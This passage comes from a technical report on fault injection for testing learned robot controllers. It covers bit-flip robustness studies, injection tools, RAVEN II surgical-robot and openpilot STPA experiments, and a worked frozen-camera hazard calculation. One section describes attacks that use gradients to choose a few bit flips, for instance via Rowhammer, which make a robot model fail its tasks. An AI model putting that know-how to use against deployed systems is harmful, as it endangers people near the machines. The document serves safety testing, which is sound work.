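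The calculation for 0.5 overstates the danger for networks that store their weights as 8-bit integers, a common way to save memory and energy. If each integer step is worth 0.01, the network stores 0.5 as 50. Flipping the highest bit, which causes the largest change a single flip can make, gives −78, or a weight of −0.78.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared bit flips in 16-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer weights, using a robot model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. With floating-point weights, one flip in the exponent of a well-chosen weight moved the output by 38 per cent of its typical size, and ten or more random flips produced invalid numbers. With integer weights, 300 random flips changed the output by only about half a per cent of its typical size.

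### Tools for injecting faults into networks

Most fault injectors for neural networks work inside the software framework that runs the network. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for programs written in Google's TensorFlow framework and uses it to test 12 of them, including networks for autonomous driving. The tool makes a copy of the network's graph of operations in which each operation can also corrupt its own result. The user specifies in a configuration file where and how to inject faults, so the same program can run with or without them.

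InjectTF is another injector for TensorFlow. Ares was an early tool for comparing how well different networks and layers tolerate bit errors. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) describes TorchFI, which modifies selected nodes in convolutional and fully connected layers; MindFI, which works with Huawei's MindSpore framework; and enpheeph, which can corrupt single bits, whole arrays of numbers or entire layers.

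These tools make it easy to inject a fault, but they don't show which faults are worth injecting. *BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended TensorFI to look for critical bits, which are bits that change the program's final output when flipped. Random injection can estimate what share of bits are critical, but it tends to miss many of the critical bits because they often cluster.

BinFI relies on the observation that larger errors in a network usually have larger effects. If flipping one bit of a number changes the output, flipping a higher bit that moves the number in the same direction should change it too. The tool can therefore use binary search to look for the boundary between harmless and critical bits. For 15 bits that are all 0, this would take four runs instead of 15.

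In tests on eight machine-learning programs, BinFI found 99.56 per cent of the critical bits, and 99.63 per cent of the bits it identified as critical were correct. It took about a fifth as long as flipping every bit would. The 2019 study used a narrow fault model. Chen and colleagues injected one temporary fault per run into the results of operations, assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, and excluded faults in weights and sensor inputs.

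### Measurements on current robot models

Two studies from 2026 apply fault injection to much larger models. Xie and colleagues tested an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft. A language model divides a task, such as obtaining an iron sword, into subtasks. A smaller controller, of a type usually trained by reinforcement learning, then chooses each action. The researchers injected random bit errors into the matrix multiplication results in both networks and repeated each trial at least 100 times.

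The language model's success rate fell sharply at an error rate of about 2 bits in 100 million. The controller tolerated error rates up to about 1 bit in 10,000, which is 5,000 times higher. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how often each network runs. The controller makes a new decision at every step and can correct the previous one, but a bad instruction from the language model may misdirect hundreds of steps.

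The language model is also more fragile internally than the controller. A few of its activations are normally far larger than the rest, and the next operation rescales all of them using their mean and spread. In one example, an error shifted the mean from 5.36 to 9.93, which distorted every value in the group. In the controller, the equivalent change was in the spread, from 7.05 to 7.21. Rescaling may also weaken the assumption behind BinFI, because one large error then affects more than its own path through the network.

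The same controller was more vulnerable to errors at some moments than at others. Errors mostly caused small detours while the agent searched for trees, but they could prevent it from finishing when it was chopping one down, which requires precise and repeated strikes. A factory robot might likewise be more vulnerable when inserting a part than when moving through free space, but this is an extrapolation from a game.

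The robot cell's planner sends new speeds continuously, so in this respect it is more like the Minecraft controller than the language model. Scheduling software is closer to the language model because its mistakes can persist for hours. The error rates themselves can't be assumed to apply to a factory, since Xie and colleagues studied chips that run at reduced voltage to save battery power.

Gao and colleagues studied deliberate attacks instead of random faults. They assumed an attacker who knows the network's weights and can flip chosen bits in memory, for instance by Rowhammer. Rowhammer disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. They used the network's gradients to estimate which flips would change the robot's movements most.

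In one set of simulated tasks, a 7-billion-parameter robot model succeeded in 88 per cent of runs before any bits were flipped. After three chosen bit flips, it failed all 50 runs. After 300 random flips, its success rate averaged about 90 per cent over five random selections. Across four sets of tasks, one to five chosen flips reduced its success rate to zero.

The number of bit flips needed to make a model fail depended heavily on its architecture. Models that compute a movement directly failed after a few flips, while two models that start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several steps needed 100 to 300. The most damaging bits were concentrated in a few layers. When Gao and colleagues protected one early layer of a direct model, containing 3.1 per cent of the weights, and let the attack choose new bits from the remaining weights, the model still succeeded in 60 per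 cent of runs after 100 flips. Similar protection did not work on a model that refines noise.

The random flips are more relevant to accidental faults, but the results offer limited reassurance because 300 flips change fewer than one in 100 million of the model's bits. Gao and colleagues call random flips harmless, although in another of their tests, successes fell from 26 to 21 out of 30 after 100 random flips. The sample is too small to tell whether this drop was due to chance.

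In a further test, a real robot arm had to place a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials without faults, in none with 100 chosen flips and in 16 with 100 random flips. The arm did slightly better with random faults than without any, which shows how much results vary between runs of a learned controller. The comparison exaggerates the value of choosing the right weights, because nearly all the chosen flips changed the sign bit, while the random ones were spread over all eight bit positions.

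### From a changed output to a hazard

Most of these results concern changed outputs or failed tasks. For safety, engineers need to know whether a fault changes the network's output, changes the machine's trajectory, or puts the machine in a hazardous state.

Suppose the arm in the robot cell is moving at 1 m/s and its planner sends a new speed every 50 milliseconds. A fault makes the planner command 2 m/s for one cycle. If the arm accelerates at 5 m/s², it reaches 1.25 m/s before the next command corrects it, and it travels about one centimetre too far. Its stopping distance briefly rises from 0.2 to 0.28 metres. The safety controller's threshold of 0.4 metres is still enough for a worker who is not moving.

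If the same wrong command lasts half a second, the arm reaches 2 m/s and needs 0.6 metres to stop. The threshold is then too small, so the arm can hit the worker. If the cell is empty, the arm follows the same wrong trajectory without any hazard. The planner's output is wrong by 1 m/s in all three cases, but only one is hazardous.

Experiments by Jha and colleagues show how large this gap can be. Earlier studies of driving networks on their own had found that up to 20 per cent of injected faults corrupted the output without warning. Jha and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults into complete driving systems over several weeks, and only 1.93 per cent of the single-bit faults led to wrong throttle, brake or steering commands. They defined a vehicle as safe while the distance it could travel without a collision exceeded its stopping distance, much like the condition for the robot cell. The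 vehicles recovered every time, and none of the 5,000 experiments violated the safety condition.

Jha and colleagues give three reasons why a temporary error in driving software may not cause a collision. The software recalculates its commands 60 to 100 times a second, so the error has little time to affect the car. Filters combine several sensor readings and smooth the commands. In many driving scenes, there is also nothing close enough to hit.

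If the 5,000 experiments were independent, finding no hazards means the true hazard rate could be as high as about 0.06 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and that limit applies only to faults and scenes like those tested. Jha and colleagues did find hazardous faults in the same systems when they used a model to choose which faults to inject. The random injections also made the software crash or hang in 7.35 per cent of cases. Jha and colleagues expected backup systems to handle this, but a factory robot may not have an equivalent backup. If its planner hangs, the risk depends largely on whether the arm stops or keeps moving at its last speed.

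Frequent recalculation offers less protection against a corrupted weight, because every new calculation uses the same wrong value. This helps to explain why three bit flips could make the robot model tested by Gao and colleagues fail. They suggest that modest errors built up over about 200 steps, but the average error per step was more than modest, at 0.105, or 62 per cent of a typical movement (0.169).

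Even an error of that relative size does not reliably predict how well a model will do the task. In one of the models that refine noise, three flips changed the movements by 57 per cent of their typical size, but even 30 flips reduced its successes by only about half. The two models had similar output errors but very different task results.

A failed task is not necessarily a hazard, but a gripper that drops a heavy workpiece could injure someone. Gao and colleagues found that three bit flips could reverse 99 per cent of the commands to a gripper while barely affecting the arm's movement. They measured this on recorded inputs rather than in a running task, so the result shows that the commands could be dangerous, but not what would have happened if a robot had carried them out.

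Injection tools usually count an output as wrong if it differs from the output of a fault-free run, so they can miss hazards that occur in both runs. If the planner overlooks a crouching worker in both, the outputs match and the tool reports no error, even though the arm is heading for the worker. To detect this hazard, engineers have to compare the distance between the arm and the worker with the arm's stopping distance, regardless of whether the outputs match.

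### Models, simulators, test benches and real machines

Engineers can inject the same fault at different stages of development. They might begin with a design model, which represents the equipment with equations and block diagrams, and then run the trained network in a simulated cell. For hardware-in-the-loop tests, they connect the real control computers to a simulated arm. In the last stage, they inject the fault into the real machine.

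| Level | Cost | Realism | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model | Low; runs can be much faster than real time | Depends on simplified equations, often without the trained network | None |
| Simulation with the trained network | Moderate; engineers need a detailed virtual cell | Includes the network's responses, but to artificial images | None |
| Hardware in the loop | High; needs real controllers and usually runs in real time | Includes real computers and message timing, but not the physical arm | Small, mainly to the electronics |
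| Real machine | Highest; each run needs equipment, preparation and supervision | Includes real images, friction and braking | Injury or damage |

Moradi and Denil argue for injecting faults into models first because engineers can then find problems earlier, when testing costs less. Their tool inserts faults into models built in Simulink, a common program for designing control systems, and compares the results with a fault-free simulation. It can also generate code for hardware-in-the-loop tests. Engineers have fewer places to inject faults when a supplier doesn't reveal a component's contents. For such components, Moradi and Denil proposed first measuring which signals affect the system most, and tried this on a model of a car's power window.

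A design model is less useful for a learned planner because nobody can replace the network with a few equations. Engineers can represent the planner by the range of speeds it might command and test the safety controller against those. That would reveal the problem with the 0.4-metre threshold, but not how the planner responds to a frozen image. Testing that response requires running the trained network on simulated images that resemble the real camera's closely enough for the network to behave normally.

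The real machine is the most realistic setting, but the injected fault may still be artificial. In the test on the real arm, a collaborator of Gao and colleagues overwrote the weights in software with the values that 100 bit flips would have produced. The experiment shows how the arm behaves with those weights, but not whether anyone could cause those flips in its memory. The researchers leave this open and note that only the smaller attacks, with one to five flips, are comparable to what others have achieved on real memory chips.

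*Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) suggests that engineers can judge whether an injected fault is realistic by comparing the errors it causes with those the real fault causes, rather than by whether the two faults look alike. By this standard, a software patch is a good substitute for a damaged camera cable if the planner receives the same stale images in both cases, but a poor one if the damaged cable also delays messages from other sensors.

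Safety precautions can also make tests on the real machine less realistic. Engineers would probably use a dummy instead of a worker and limit the arm's speed. At 0.25 m/s, the arm in the robot cell needs only about 3 centimetres to stop, so the safety controller would pass every test with its 0.4-metre threshold. The hazard appears only at higher speeds, which engineers can test more safely in simulation, using braking data measured on the real arm with nobody nearby.

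## Turning loss scenarios into fault-injection experiments

Engineers have to add detail to a loss scenario before they can inject it as a fault, even in a simulated cell with measured braking data. "The camera link freezes as the worker enters" gives a cause and a moment, but an injection tool needs a variable to overwrite, a value to put there, a condition for starting and a time to stop. How much of this the engineers have to add depends on how detailed the analyst made the scenario. The STPA literature allows very different levels of detail, according to *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on hazards that arise without a broken part.

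### From an unsafe control action to a test run

The translation has eight steps:

1. Choose an unsafe control action and write its context in quantities that the test can measure. "A person is close" might become "the gap is less than 0.9 metres".
2. List the causal factors from its loss scenarios.
3. For each factor, find the place in the software where it would appear, the variable it would change and the type of fault that imitates it.
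4. Turn the context into a trigger.
5. Set the range of values and the duration.
6. Run the test, along with a fault-free run for comparison.
7. Classify the result using a pass criterion derived from the hazard.
8. Return anything unexpected to the control structure.

The third step requires the most knowledge of the software, but the *STPA Handbook* helps engineers begin. It divides loss scenarios into two types with two subtypes each, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises. The subtypes correspond to four places in the control loop: the controller, the feedback it receives, the path its commands take and the controlled process. Engineers therefore look at the sensors and their messages for a scenario about feedback, and at the arm and its brakes for one about the process.

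Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) illustrate the fourth step in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*. They tested openpilot, a program that steers a car and controls its distance from the car in front. According to their analysis, accelerating is hazardous when the car is less than two to three seconds behind the one in front and is gaining on it. They used these two conditions to trigger the fault and kept it active as long as both held.

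The conditions for a trigger may never occur during a run, in which case the tool injects nothing. This happened in 1,962 of the 5,640 runs that Rubaiyat and colleagues planned in this way. As with dormant faults, engineers should exclude these runs from the count or change the workload so that the conditions occur.

Engineers need the pass criterion before the first run. Khastgir (2021) divides hazard-based testing for cars into three steps, which are identifying the hazards, creating test scenarios for them and defining the pass criteria. In VALU3S's factory test case *UC11_TC_28*, engineers inject faults into a robot cell that inspects car bodies, and the expected result is that the robot will "handle errors and continue operating in normal mode". This result is not tied to a hazard and sets no measurable limit. The robot also should not continue in normal mode if the camera has frozen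 and a worker is nearby.

### The RAVEN II surgical robot

*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen, Leveson and colleagues, 2015) gives the most complete example of the procedure, applying it to RAVEN II, an open-source surgical research robot. RAVEN II's control software has no learned component, so the study can show how to turn loss scenarios into fault-injection experiments but not how a trained network responds to faults.

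A surgeon operates the robot from a console with tool handles and a foot pedal. The control software receives the console's messages over a network and converts them into motor commands. A separate industrial computer, a programmable logic controller (PLC), operates the brakes. The software and the PLC each have four states: emergency stop, initialisation, pedal up and pedal down. The two synchronise every millisecond over a USB connection. During initialisation, also called homing, the arms move from their resting position into the surgical field.

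The main safety mechanism is a watchdog signal that the software continuously sends to the PLC. If the software detects a motor command above the safe current limit, it stops sending the signal, and the PLC puts the robot into emergency stop.

The STPA identified three hazards: an arm or instrument moves in an unintended way, it collides with something or comes under mechanical stress, or the robot stops responding during an operation. One unsafe control action occurs when the software sends a motor command while its own state is "pedal up" and the PLC's is "pedal down". The brakes are then off even though the surgeon is not supposed to be moving the arm. Possible causes include a wrong input from the PLC, a faulty USB connection and an incorrect process model in the software.

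Alemzadeh and colleagues stored each unsafe control action and its possible causes in a scenario library. A second module, called fault-injection strategies, listed the functions most likely to produce each scenario, their key variables and the variables' normal ranges. The researchers obtained these from the source code and the robot's architecture. To simulate a faulty USB connection, they chose the function that reads packets from the PLC and held the PLC's reported state at 0, which the software interprets as an emergency stop.

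The rest of the system automated the runs. One module replayed a recorded surgical movement so that no surgeon had to operate the console. A relay gave the start signal that normally comes from a physical button. The data collector saved the fault's parameters, the robot's trajectory and any detected errors in a database.

### When the injector causes the hazard

The researchers built two injectors because the first was too slow for part of the software. The run-time injector extends GDB, a common debugger. When the trigger condition occurs, it pauses the program at a breakpoint, changes the variable and resumes the program. Engineers can use it to corrupt data that exist only at run time.

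The pause is a problem in the control thread, which calculates the arm's movements. This thread has one millisecond to finish its calculations and communicate with the USB boards. The breakpoints made it miss this deadline, so the calculations failed and the instruments vibrated and moved unintentionally. Unintended movement was one of the hazards under study, and the injector could cause it regardless of the value injected.

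For the control thread, they used a compile-time injector instead. It writes the fault and its trigger into the source code and recompiles the program. This adds almost no delay while the robot is running, but each new fault requires a new build.

The robot cell's planner has a 50-millisecond cycle, so a short pause would do less harm there. Engineers should still test the injector by overwriting a variable with the value it already has. If the arm moves differently than it does without the injector, the injector itself is disturbing the experiment.

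### What the injections did to the robot

Alemzadeh and colleagues simulated 45 scenarios by injecting faults at 25 locations in 13 software functions, and ran 2,146 experiments on the robot. Most of the faults either had no visible effect or had effects that the data collector did not record completely because the system hung or crashed. The incomplete records are unlikely to be random, since a hang can itself be a hazard during surgery. The 2,146 runs therefore can't provide a reliable hazard rate.

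To check that the effects they had seen were reproducible, the researchers repeated selected scenarios in 368 further injections and recorded the results by hand. These are some of their examples:

| Imitated cause | Injected fault | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong console input | Tool position and orientation out of range in every 10th, 100th or 500th packet | 40 | Small jumps, no movement or an emergency stop |
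| Faulty control algorithm | Motor current command held at −1000 | 1 | Both arms jumped and their cables broke |
| Faulty control algorithm | Motor velocity estimate set to zero from time to time | 5 | An instrument hit the floor of the surgical field during homing; no effect afterwards |
| Faulty control algorithm | Wrong motor position | 10 | The current check triggered an emergency stop |
| Faulty USB connection | PLC state held at 0 | 12 | The robot did not start, or stopped |
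| Faulty USB connection | Motor current command held at a random value | 5 | No effect during homing; afterwards the arms jumped and cables broke |

Whether a fault caused damage could depend on the phase in which it occurred. A false velocity estimate mattered only during homing, while a false current command sent over USB mattered only afterwards. This supports using context as a trigger, although some of these results rest on very few runs because the most violent faults broke cables that each took almost an hour to repair.

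After homing, the false PLC state made the software treat the PLC as stopped. The software went into emergency stop and no longer sent the watchdog signal. This reaction caused the PLC to stop, which made the software's initially wrong process model correct.

The researchers tested the safety mechanisms in 23 scenarios by corrupting the console inputs or the control algorithm. Six scenarios led to unintended movement, a collision or cable damage. The current check stopped the robot in nine, the system hung without potential harm in four, and three had no effect. These add up to 22, and the paper doesn't explain the missing scenario.

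Most of the undetected hazards came from faults in the communication over USB or with the PLC. In 17 such scenarios, the surgical robot did not start, stopped moving or no longer responded. A surgical robot that stops during an operation endangers the patient, but an arm that stops in a factory robot cell usually only delays production. Engineers can therefore reuse the injection method for a production system, but they have to reclassify the results using that system's hazards.

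### Choosing values that matter

The same group also used both types of injector in a related study, *A Software Framework for Simulation of Safety Hazards in Robotic Surgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015). They injected 5,500 faults into a RAVEN II simulator and 110 into the real robot, using scenarios from reports of surgical incidents. On the real robot, 96 of the 110 faults caused the intended hazard scenario.

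Some of the faults that had no effect changed console packets to values within the normal range. Each packet contains only a small increment of movement, so changing a few of them hardly moved the instrument. Out-of-range values had a much greater effect when the injector repeated them for a long time, because the robot's position calculations then failed.

Engineers should inject plausible wrong values as well as extreme ones. In the robot cell, 2 m/s is within the arm's rated speed and is dangerous only because a worker is nearby. A learned planner might produce such a command even when no part is broken, and a simple range check would let it through. For this kind of controller, engineers should choose wrong values that would be acceptable in another context and hold them long enough to affect the arm's movement.

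### The comparison with real incidents

Alemzadeh and colleagues compared their scenarios with reports on the da Vinci, a commercial surgical robot, in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database. In 2011, a da Vinci instrument moved unexpectedly during a hysterectomy and caused a small bleed. In 2012, repeated system errors caused a surgeon to lose control of the robot's arms about three and a half hours into pancreatic surgery, and the team had to convert to open surgery. The researchers linked both events to their scenario of faulty console inputs.

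This comparison shows that the hazards are realistic. It is weaker evidence that STPA predicted them, because the researchers had used almost 1,500 incident reports from the same database to define the accidents they analysed. The da Vinci is also a different robot, so a similar malfunction in RAVEN II doesn't establish what caused the reported events.

### A frozen camera in the robot cell

The same procedure can turn the robot cell's frozen-camera scenario into an experiment. The cell and its figures are invented, so the results below are calculations rather than test data.

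Suppose a worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the worker at 0.5 m/s. If the camera image freezes for 0.3 seconds, the worker advances 0.48 metres and the arm 0.15 metres, so the gap shrinks by 0.63 metres before the planner receives a new image.

With the same reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking deceleration of 5 m/s² as before, the gap at the moment of the stop command must be at least

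$$D_{\min} = 0.5 \times 0.1 + \frac{0.5^2}{2 \times 5} + 1.6\left(0.1 + \frac{0.5}{5}\right) = 0.395 \text{ metres}.$$

Suppose also that the planner normally commands a stop when its image shows a person within 0.8 metres. This leaves plenty of room when the camera works. But if the image freezes at a gap of 0.9 metres, the next image shows the worker only 0.27 metres away, which is too late. The experiment then looks like this:

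| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | The planner does not command a stop as the worker and the moving arm approach each other |
| Causal factor | The camera link freezes |
| Location and variable | The latest image at the planner's input |
| Fault model | The last image before the trigger replaces every new image for 0.3 seconds, or six planner cycles |
| Trigger | The true gap falls below 0.9 metres while the arm and the worker are moving towards each other |
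| Pass criterion | The planner or the safety controller commands a stop while the true gap is at least 0.395 metres |
| Readouts | True gap, arm speed, and the time and source of the stop command |

The trigger and the pass criterion both use the true gap, which a simulator can supply. The planner's information would be useless because the fault corrupts it.

The result depends heavily on the distance at which the freeze begins. If it begins at more than 1.025 metres, the camera recovers in time for the planner to stop the arm. If it begins at less than 0.8 metres, the frozen image already shows the worker close enough for the planner to command a stop. At this closing speed, the distance stays in the dangerous range between these values for about a tenth of a second. Engineers should therefore repeat the test with triggers from perhaps 0.7 to 1.1 metres, in steps of 5 centimetres, and with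 shorter and longer freezes.

Testers also have to decide what happens to the image timestamps. If the network connection stalled, the last image would keep its old timestamp, which the planner's software could detect. If the camera kept sending the same image with new timestamps, the fault would be harder to detect. The loss scenario covers both cases, so it needs two fault models.

In theory, the safety controller prevents the collision in either case. It commands a stop at 0.4 metres and the arm needs 0.395 metres to stop, leaving a margin of 5 millimetres. But if the controller's distance sensor updates only every 50 milliseconds, the gap can shrink by 10.5 centimetres between readings, so the stop command may come when only 0.295 metres remain. About one run in 20 would pass. The fault is in the camera, but the test would reveal a weakness in the safety controller that stays hidden while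 the planner is working normally.

### Which scenarios can become injections

A loss scenario involving a frozen image is easy to turn into a fault-injection experiment because engineers know what the defect does to the signal. Other loss scenarios are harder to convert, and some have no equivalent in fault injection.

| Translation | Scenario in the robot cell | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The camera freezes, the stop command arrives late, or worn brakes halve the deceleration | Repeat the image, delay the message or reduce the simulated deceleration |
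| Through a stand-in | The planner does not recognise a crouching worker | Remove the worker from the planner's image or overwrite its commanded speed |
| None | The training images come only from day shifts, or nobody is responsible for the stopping threshold after retraining | Review the dataset records and the engineers' responsibilities |

When engineers can't reproduce a cause directly, they can use a stand-in that imitates its result. Researchers hardly needed a stand-in to give RAVEN II a wrong process model, because they could overwrite the variable where its software stored the PLC's state. The planner has no known variable for "the cell is empty", so engineers can force it to output the speed it would normally use in an empty cell.

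Having the simulator draw the camera image without the worker may be a better stand-in than a fixed output. The planner then responds to an apparently empty cell and sets a speed that still depends on the arm's position. With a fixed output, engineers have to guess that speed.

Stand-ins are likely to make up a large part of any campaign with a learned controller. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) attributes many loss scenarios to flawed process models or inadequate control algorithms. The planner's process model and control algorithm are both somewhere in the network's weights.

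For scenarios in which no part is broken, *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* adds an explicit description of the triggering circumstances to STPA. For the crouching worker, these might be dim light and a conveyor that hides the worker's legs. Engineers can then produce images with these conditions and test the network on them. According to the paper, analysts may miss many triggering circumstances if they consider only known weaknesses.

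Engineers can't inject poor training or unclear responsibility directly because neither is a state of the running system. They can reproduce some of the consequences, for example by running the retrained planner with the old 0.4-metre threshold, or by training a second planner only on daytime images and testing it at night. These experiments show how serious the problems would be, but not whether the company's own dataset lacks night-time images or whether anyone would remember to check the threshold.

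### What a stand-in shows about a learned component

In the openpilot experiments, Rubaiyat and colleagues injected faults into both the input and the output of a vision network, so the two can be compared directly. They altered the camera images to imitate rain, fog and other conditions, and they corrupted the lane-marking positions that the network produced.

| Injected fault | Active faults | Faults that led to a hazard |
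|---|---|---|
| Wrong lane positions at the output | 540 | 539 |
| Rain in the image | 140 | 130 |
| Snow in the image | 140 | 57 |
| Fog, changed brightness or blur in the image | 405 | 0 |

The first row, the stand-in, shows that openpilot's steering could not handle wrong lane positions, whatever their cause. It does not show which weather would make the network produce them. The network handled the artificial fog, but someone who saw only this row might expect fog to be as dangerous as rain.

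Openpilot's own vision software was not open source, so the researchers built a replacement using a small neural network with ten hidden units. The image results therefore describe the replacement, not the network that openpilot used in cars. The stand-in results are more informative about openpilot itself because those experiments tested its real steering code.

The difference between the two kinds of test can be written as a sum over the possible output errors $e$ in a situation $s$:

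$$P(\text{hazard} \mid s) = \sum_e P(e \mid s)\, P(\text{hazard} \mid e, s).$$

A stand-in tests the chance that a given error leads to a hazard. Finding the chance that the network makes this error requires testing the network itself. A stand-in can also give misleading results if its errors have the wrong form. A network might overlook a crouching worker for two continuous seconds, whereas random errors of the same average size would come and go, giving the planner many chances to recover.

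Engineers can still use stand-ins to work out how good the network has to be. In the robot cell, the stop command must come before the gap falls below 0.395 metres. At a closing speed of 2.1 m/s, the gap takes 0.193 seconds to shrink from 0.8 metres to that limit. In the worst case, the worker crosses the 0.8-metre line just after the camera takes an image. If the planner then misses the worker in the next two images and recognises them in the third, 0.15 seconds have passed and the arm can still stop in time. A third miss raises the delay to 0.2 seconds, which is too long.

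The network tests therefore need to measure how often the planner overlooks a crouching worker in three or more consecutive images. An error rate for single images is not enough to calculate this, because mistakes on consecutive images are rarely independent.

The same method can show that an error matters less than expected. Rubaiyat and colleagues corrupted the vision system's estimate of the distance to the car in front 557 times without causing a hazard, because openpilot relied mainly on radar to measure that distance. When they corrupted the radar data as well, 152 of 557 faults led to a hazard. Engineers could use such results to decide which network outputs need the most testing, as long as they also check what happens when the backup fails.

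### Returning the results to STPA

When an experiment does not produce the predicted hazard, engineers should record why, because the result is easy to misread. The safety controller may have prevented the hazard, the trigger may have failed to fire, or the simulation may have left out something important, such as the sensor's update interval. The unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard worked.

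In the openpilot runs with STPA triggers, 914 of the 1,316 hazards followed an alert to the driver, and the other 402 came without one. The average time between alert and hazard was 2.71 to 6.08 seconds, depending on the driving scenario, which is longer than the 1.8-second average driver reaction time that Rubaiyat and colleagues cite. In the cases with an alert, the software detected a problem but did not prevent the hazard, so safety depended on the driver. If a factory test gives a similar result, the control structure should include the operator and the signal meant to warn them.

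Sometimes a hazard occurs through an unexpected sequence of events. In some runs, the car left its lane because of a vision fault and then hit the car in front while steering back. The context table for acceleration and braking contained only speed and distance, so it could not represent this sequence. An analyst could add the car's position in the lane to the table and look for further unsafe combinations.

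Results can also show that the control structure is wrong. The original RAVEN II specification required the PLC to monitor the motors and brakes, but Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the robot they tested had no such feedback. A control structure based on the specification would have included a signal that did not exist. The researchers also found no monitoring of the homing process or the USB communication, and no hardware check for unsafe motor commands. In the dissertation *Data-driven resiliency assessment of medical cyber-physical systems*, Alemzadeh (2016) developed a monitor that calculates a command's physical effect on the robot and detects unsafe commands before they do harm.

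The frozen-camera test would add two entries to the analysis of the robot cell. The arrow from the distance sensor to the safety controller should include the 50-millisecond update interval. The planner also needs a new constraint to stop the arm when its latest image is too old. Since it checks only every 50 milliseconds and has 0.193 seconds in total, the limit for the image's age would be about 0.14 seconds. This constraint does not protect against a camera that puts new timestamps on old images, so that scenario stays open.

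Simulation can also reveal flawed assumptions about a system's surroundings. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (2023) combines parts of STPA with a logical model and a driving simulator to help engineers find loss scenarios that involve such assumptions. It is a proof of concept that uses a simple car door lock, so its usefulness for a factory is unknown.

These experiments work only if engineers can trace each test back to the analysis. In *Aplicação Integrada de STPA e CoFI para Derivação de Casos de Teste*, a student project on mobile robots that work around people, Gonçalves, Martins and colleagues (2026) note that safety analysis and test design are often done separately, with no explicit link between safety constraints and tests. They combine STPA with CoFI (Conformance and Fault Injection), a method that derives test cases from finite state machines. Hirata and Ambrósio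 (2022) investigated the same combination for safety-critical software. CoFI should suit the safety controller, which has a few clearly defined states. The planner has no such list of states, so engineers would have to model its permitted commands instead.

In the robot cell, engineers could label each run with the numbers of its unsafe control action and loss scenario, and with the planner version. When they retrain the planner, they can then find every result that depended on the old version and repeat those tests.

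## Whether STPA guidance finds more hazards than random injection

Writing contexts, triggers and pass criteria takes time that engineers could spend running more tests. This work is worthwhile only if the chosen faults reveal more hazards than the same faults injected at random moments. In their review of 92 papers, Morozov and colleagues list one study that combines STPA with fault injection, the openpilot study by Rubaiyat and colleagues, which concerns a car. The review's search excluded abstracts that mentioned medicine, health, security or attacks, which probably explains why it lists neither the RAVEN II study nor the later work by the same group.

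### The driving experiment

Openpilot is open-source software from Comma.ai. Rubaiyat and colleagues tested version 0.4.2, which steered by following the lane markings that a neural network found in camera images.

The program came with a simulator that ran the real control software but assumed a straight, endless road with the car always at the centre of its lane. The researchers added the small replacement network described earlier, along with recorded road images that shifted sideways as the simulated car drifted. Simulating about 30 seconds of driving took four and a half minutes.

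They identified three hazards with STPA: the car gets too close to the one ahead (H1), it brakes to a stop with no car ahead (H2), or it leaves its lane (H3). They applied the four types of unsafe control action to accelerating, braking and steering. For accelerating and braking, they described the context by whether the car was closing in on the one ahead and by the headway time, which is the distance between the two cars divided by the following car's speed.

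| Headway time | Closing in? | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | No | None |
| Too short | Yes | Accelerating, or not braking (H1) |
| Long enough | No | Braking, or not accelerating (H2) |
| Long enough | Yes | Accelerating, or not braking (H1) |

At the starting speed of 60 mph, the limit of two to three seconds meant a gap of about 54 to 80 metres. The first row of the table is doubtful because a car that is already too close and accelerates from the same speed as the car ahead will begin to close the gap a moment later. Guided injection would not start a fault in that context, but random injection could.

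The faults affected three sources of data:

- **Radar:** random errors in the readings, a real car that disappears, a car that does not exist, or no data at all.
- **Car sensors:** a speed anywhere from zero to twice the cruising speed, or a steering angle wrong by up to 45 degrees.
- **Camera:** rain, fog, snow, dirt, blur and changes in contrast or brightness in the images, as well as missing or wrong values at the network's output.

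None of the faults changed the network's weights or internal calculations.

The researchers used five driving scenarios, in which the car ahead drove at a steady 40 mph, drove at a steady 25 mph, sped up and then slowed down, slowed down and then sped up, or came to a stop. They planned 1,128 runs for each scenario, 5,640 in total. In a second set of 5,640 runs, they injected the same number of faults into the same variables but started each fault at a random time.

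### Two ways of counting the hazards

| | STPA triggers | Random times |
|---|---|---|
| Planned runs | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Runs in which the fault became active | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Runs with a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per active fault | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per planned run | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Hazards without an alert | 402 | 877 |

Rubaiyat and colleagues define hazard coverage as the probability that an active fault leads to a hazard. On this measure, STPA guidance scored 6.8 percentage points higher than random injection overall, and it scored higher in all five driving scenarios. But random injection produced 318 more hazards from the same number of planned runs, because the trigger never fired in 1,962 of the STPA-guided runs.

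At four and a half minutes each, those idle runs would take about six days of computing time. Engineers could avoid most of them if the simulator repeats runs exactly. A guided run is identical to a fault-free one until the trigger fires, so a single fault-free run of each scenario shows whether the trigger condition will occur, and engineers can drop the runs in which it does not. The rate per active fault is then the fairer comparison.

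### Why the advantage may be smaller than it looks

The higher rate per active fault comes partly from better timing and partly from the triggers changing the mix of active faults. For example, both sets included 620 planned runs with a non-existent car on the radar, which seldom caused a hazard, and 980 with a wrong distance estimate from the camera, which never did. With STPA triggers, only 155 of the radar faults and 557 of the camera faults became active, so these mostly harmless faults made up a smaller share of all active faults.

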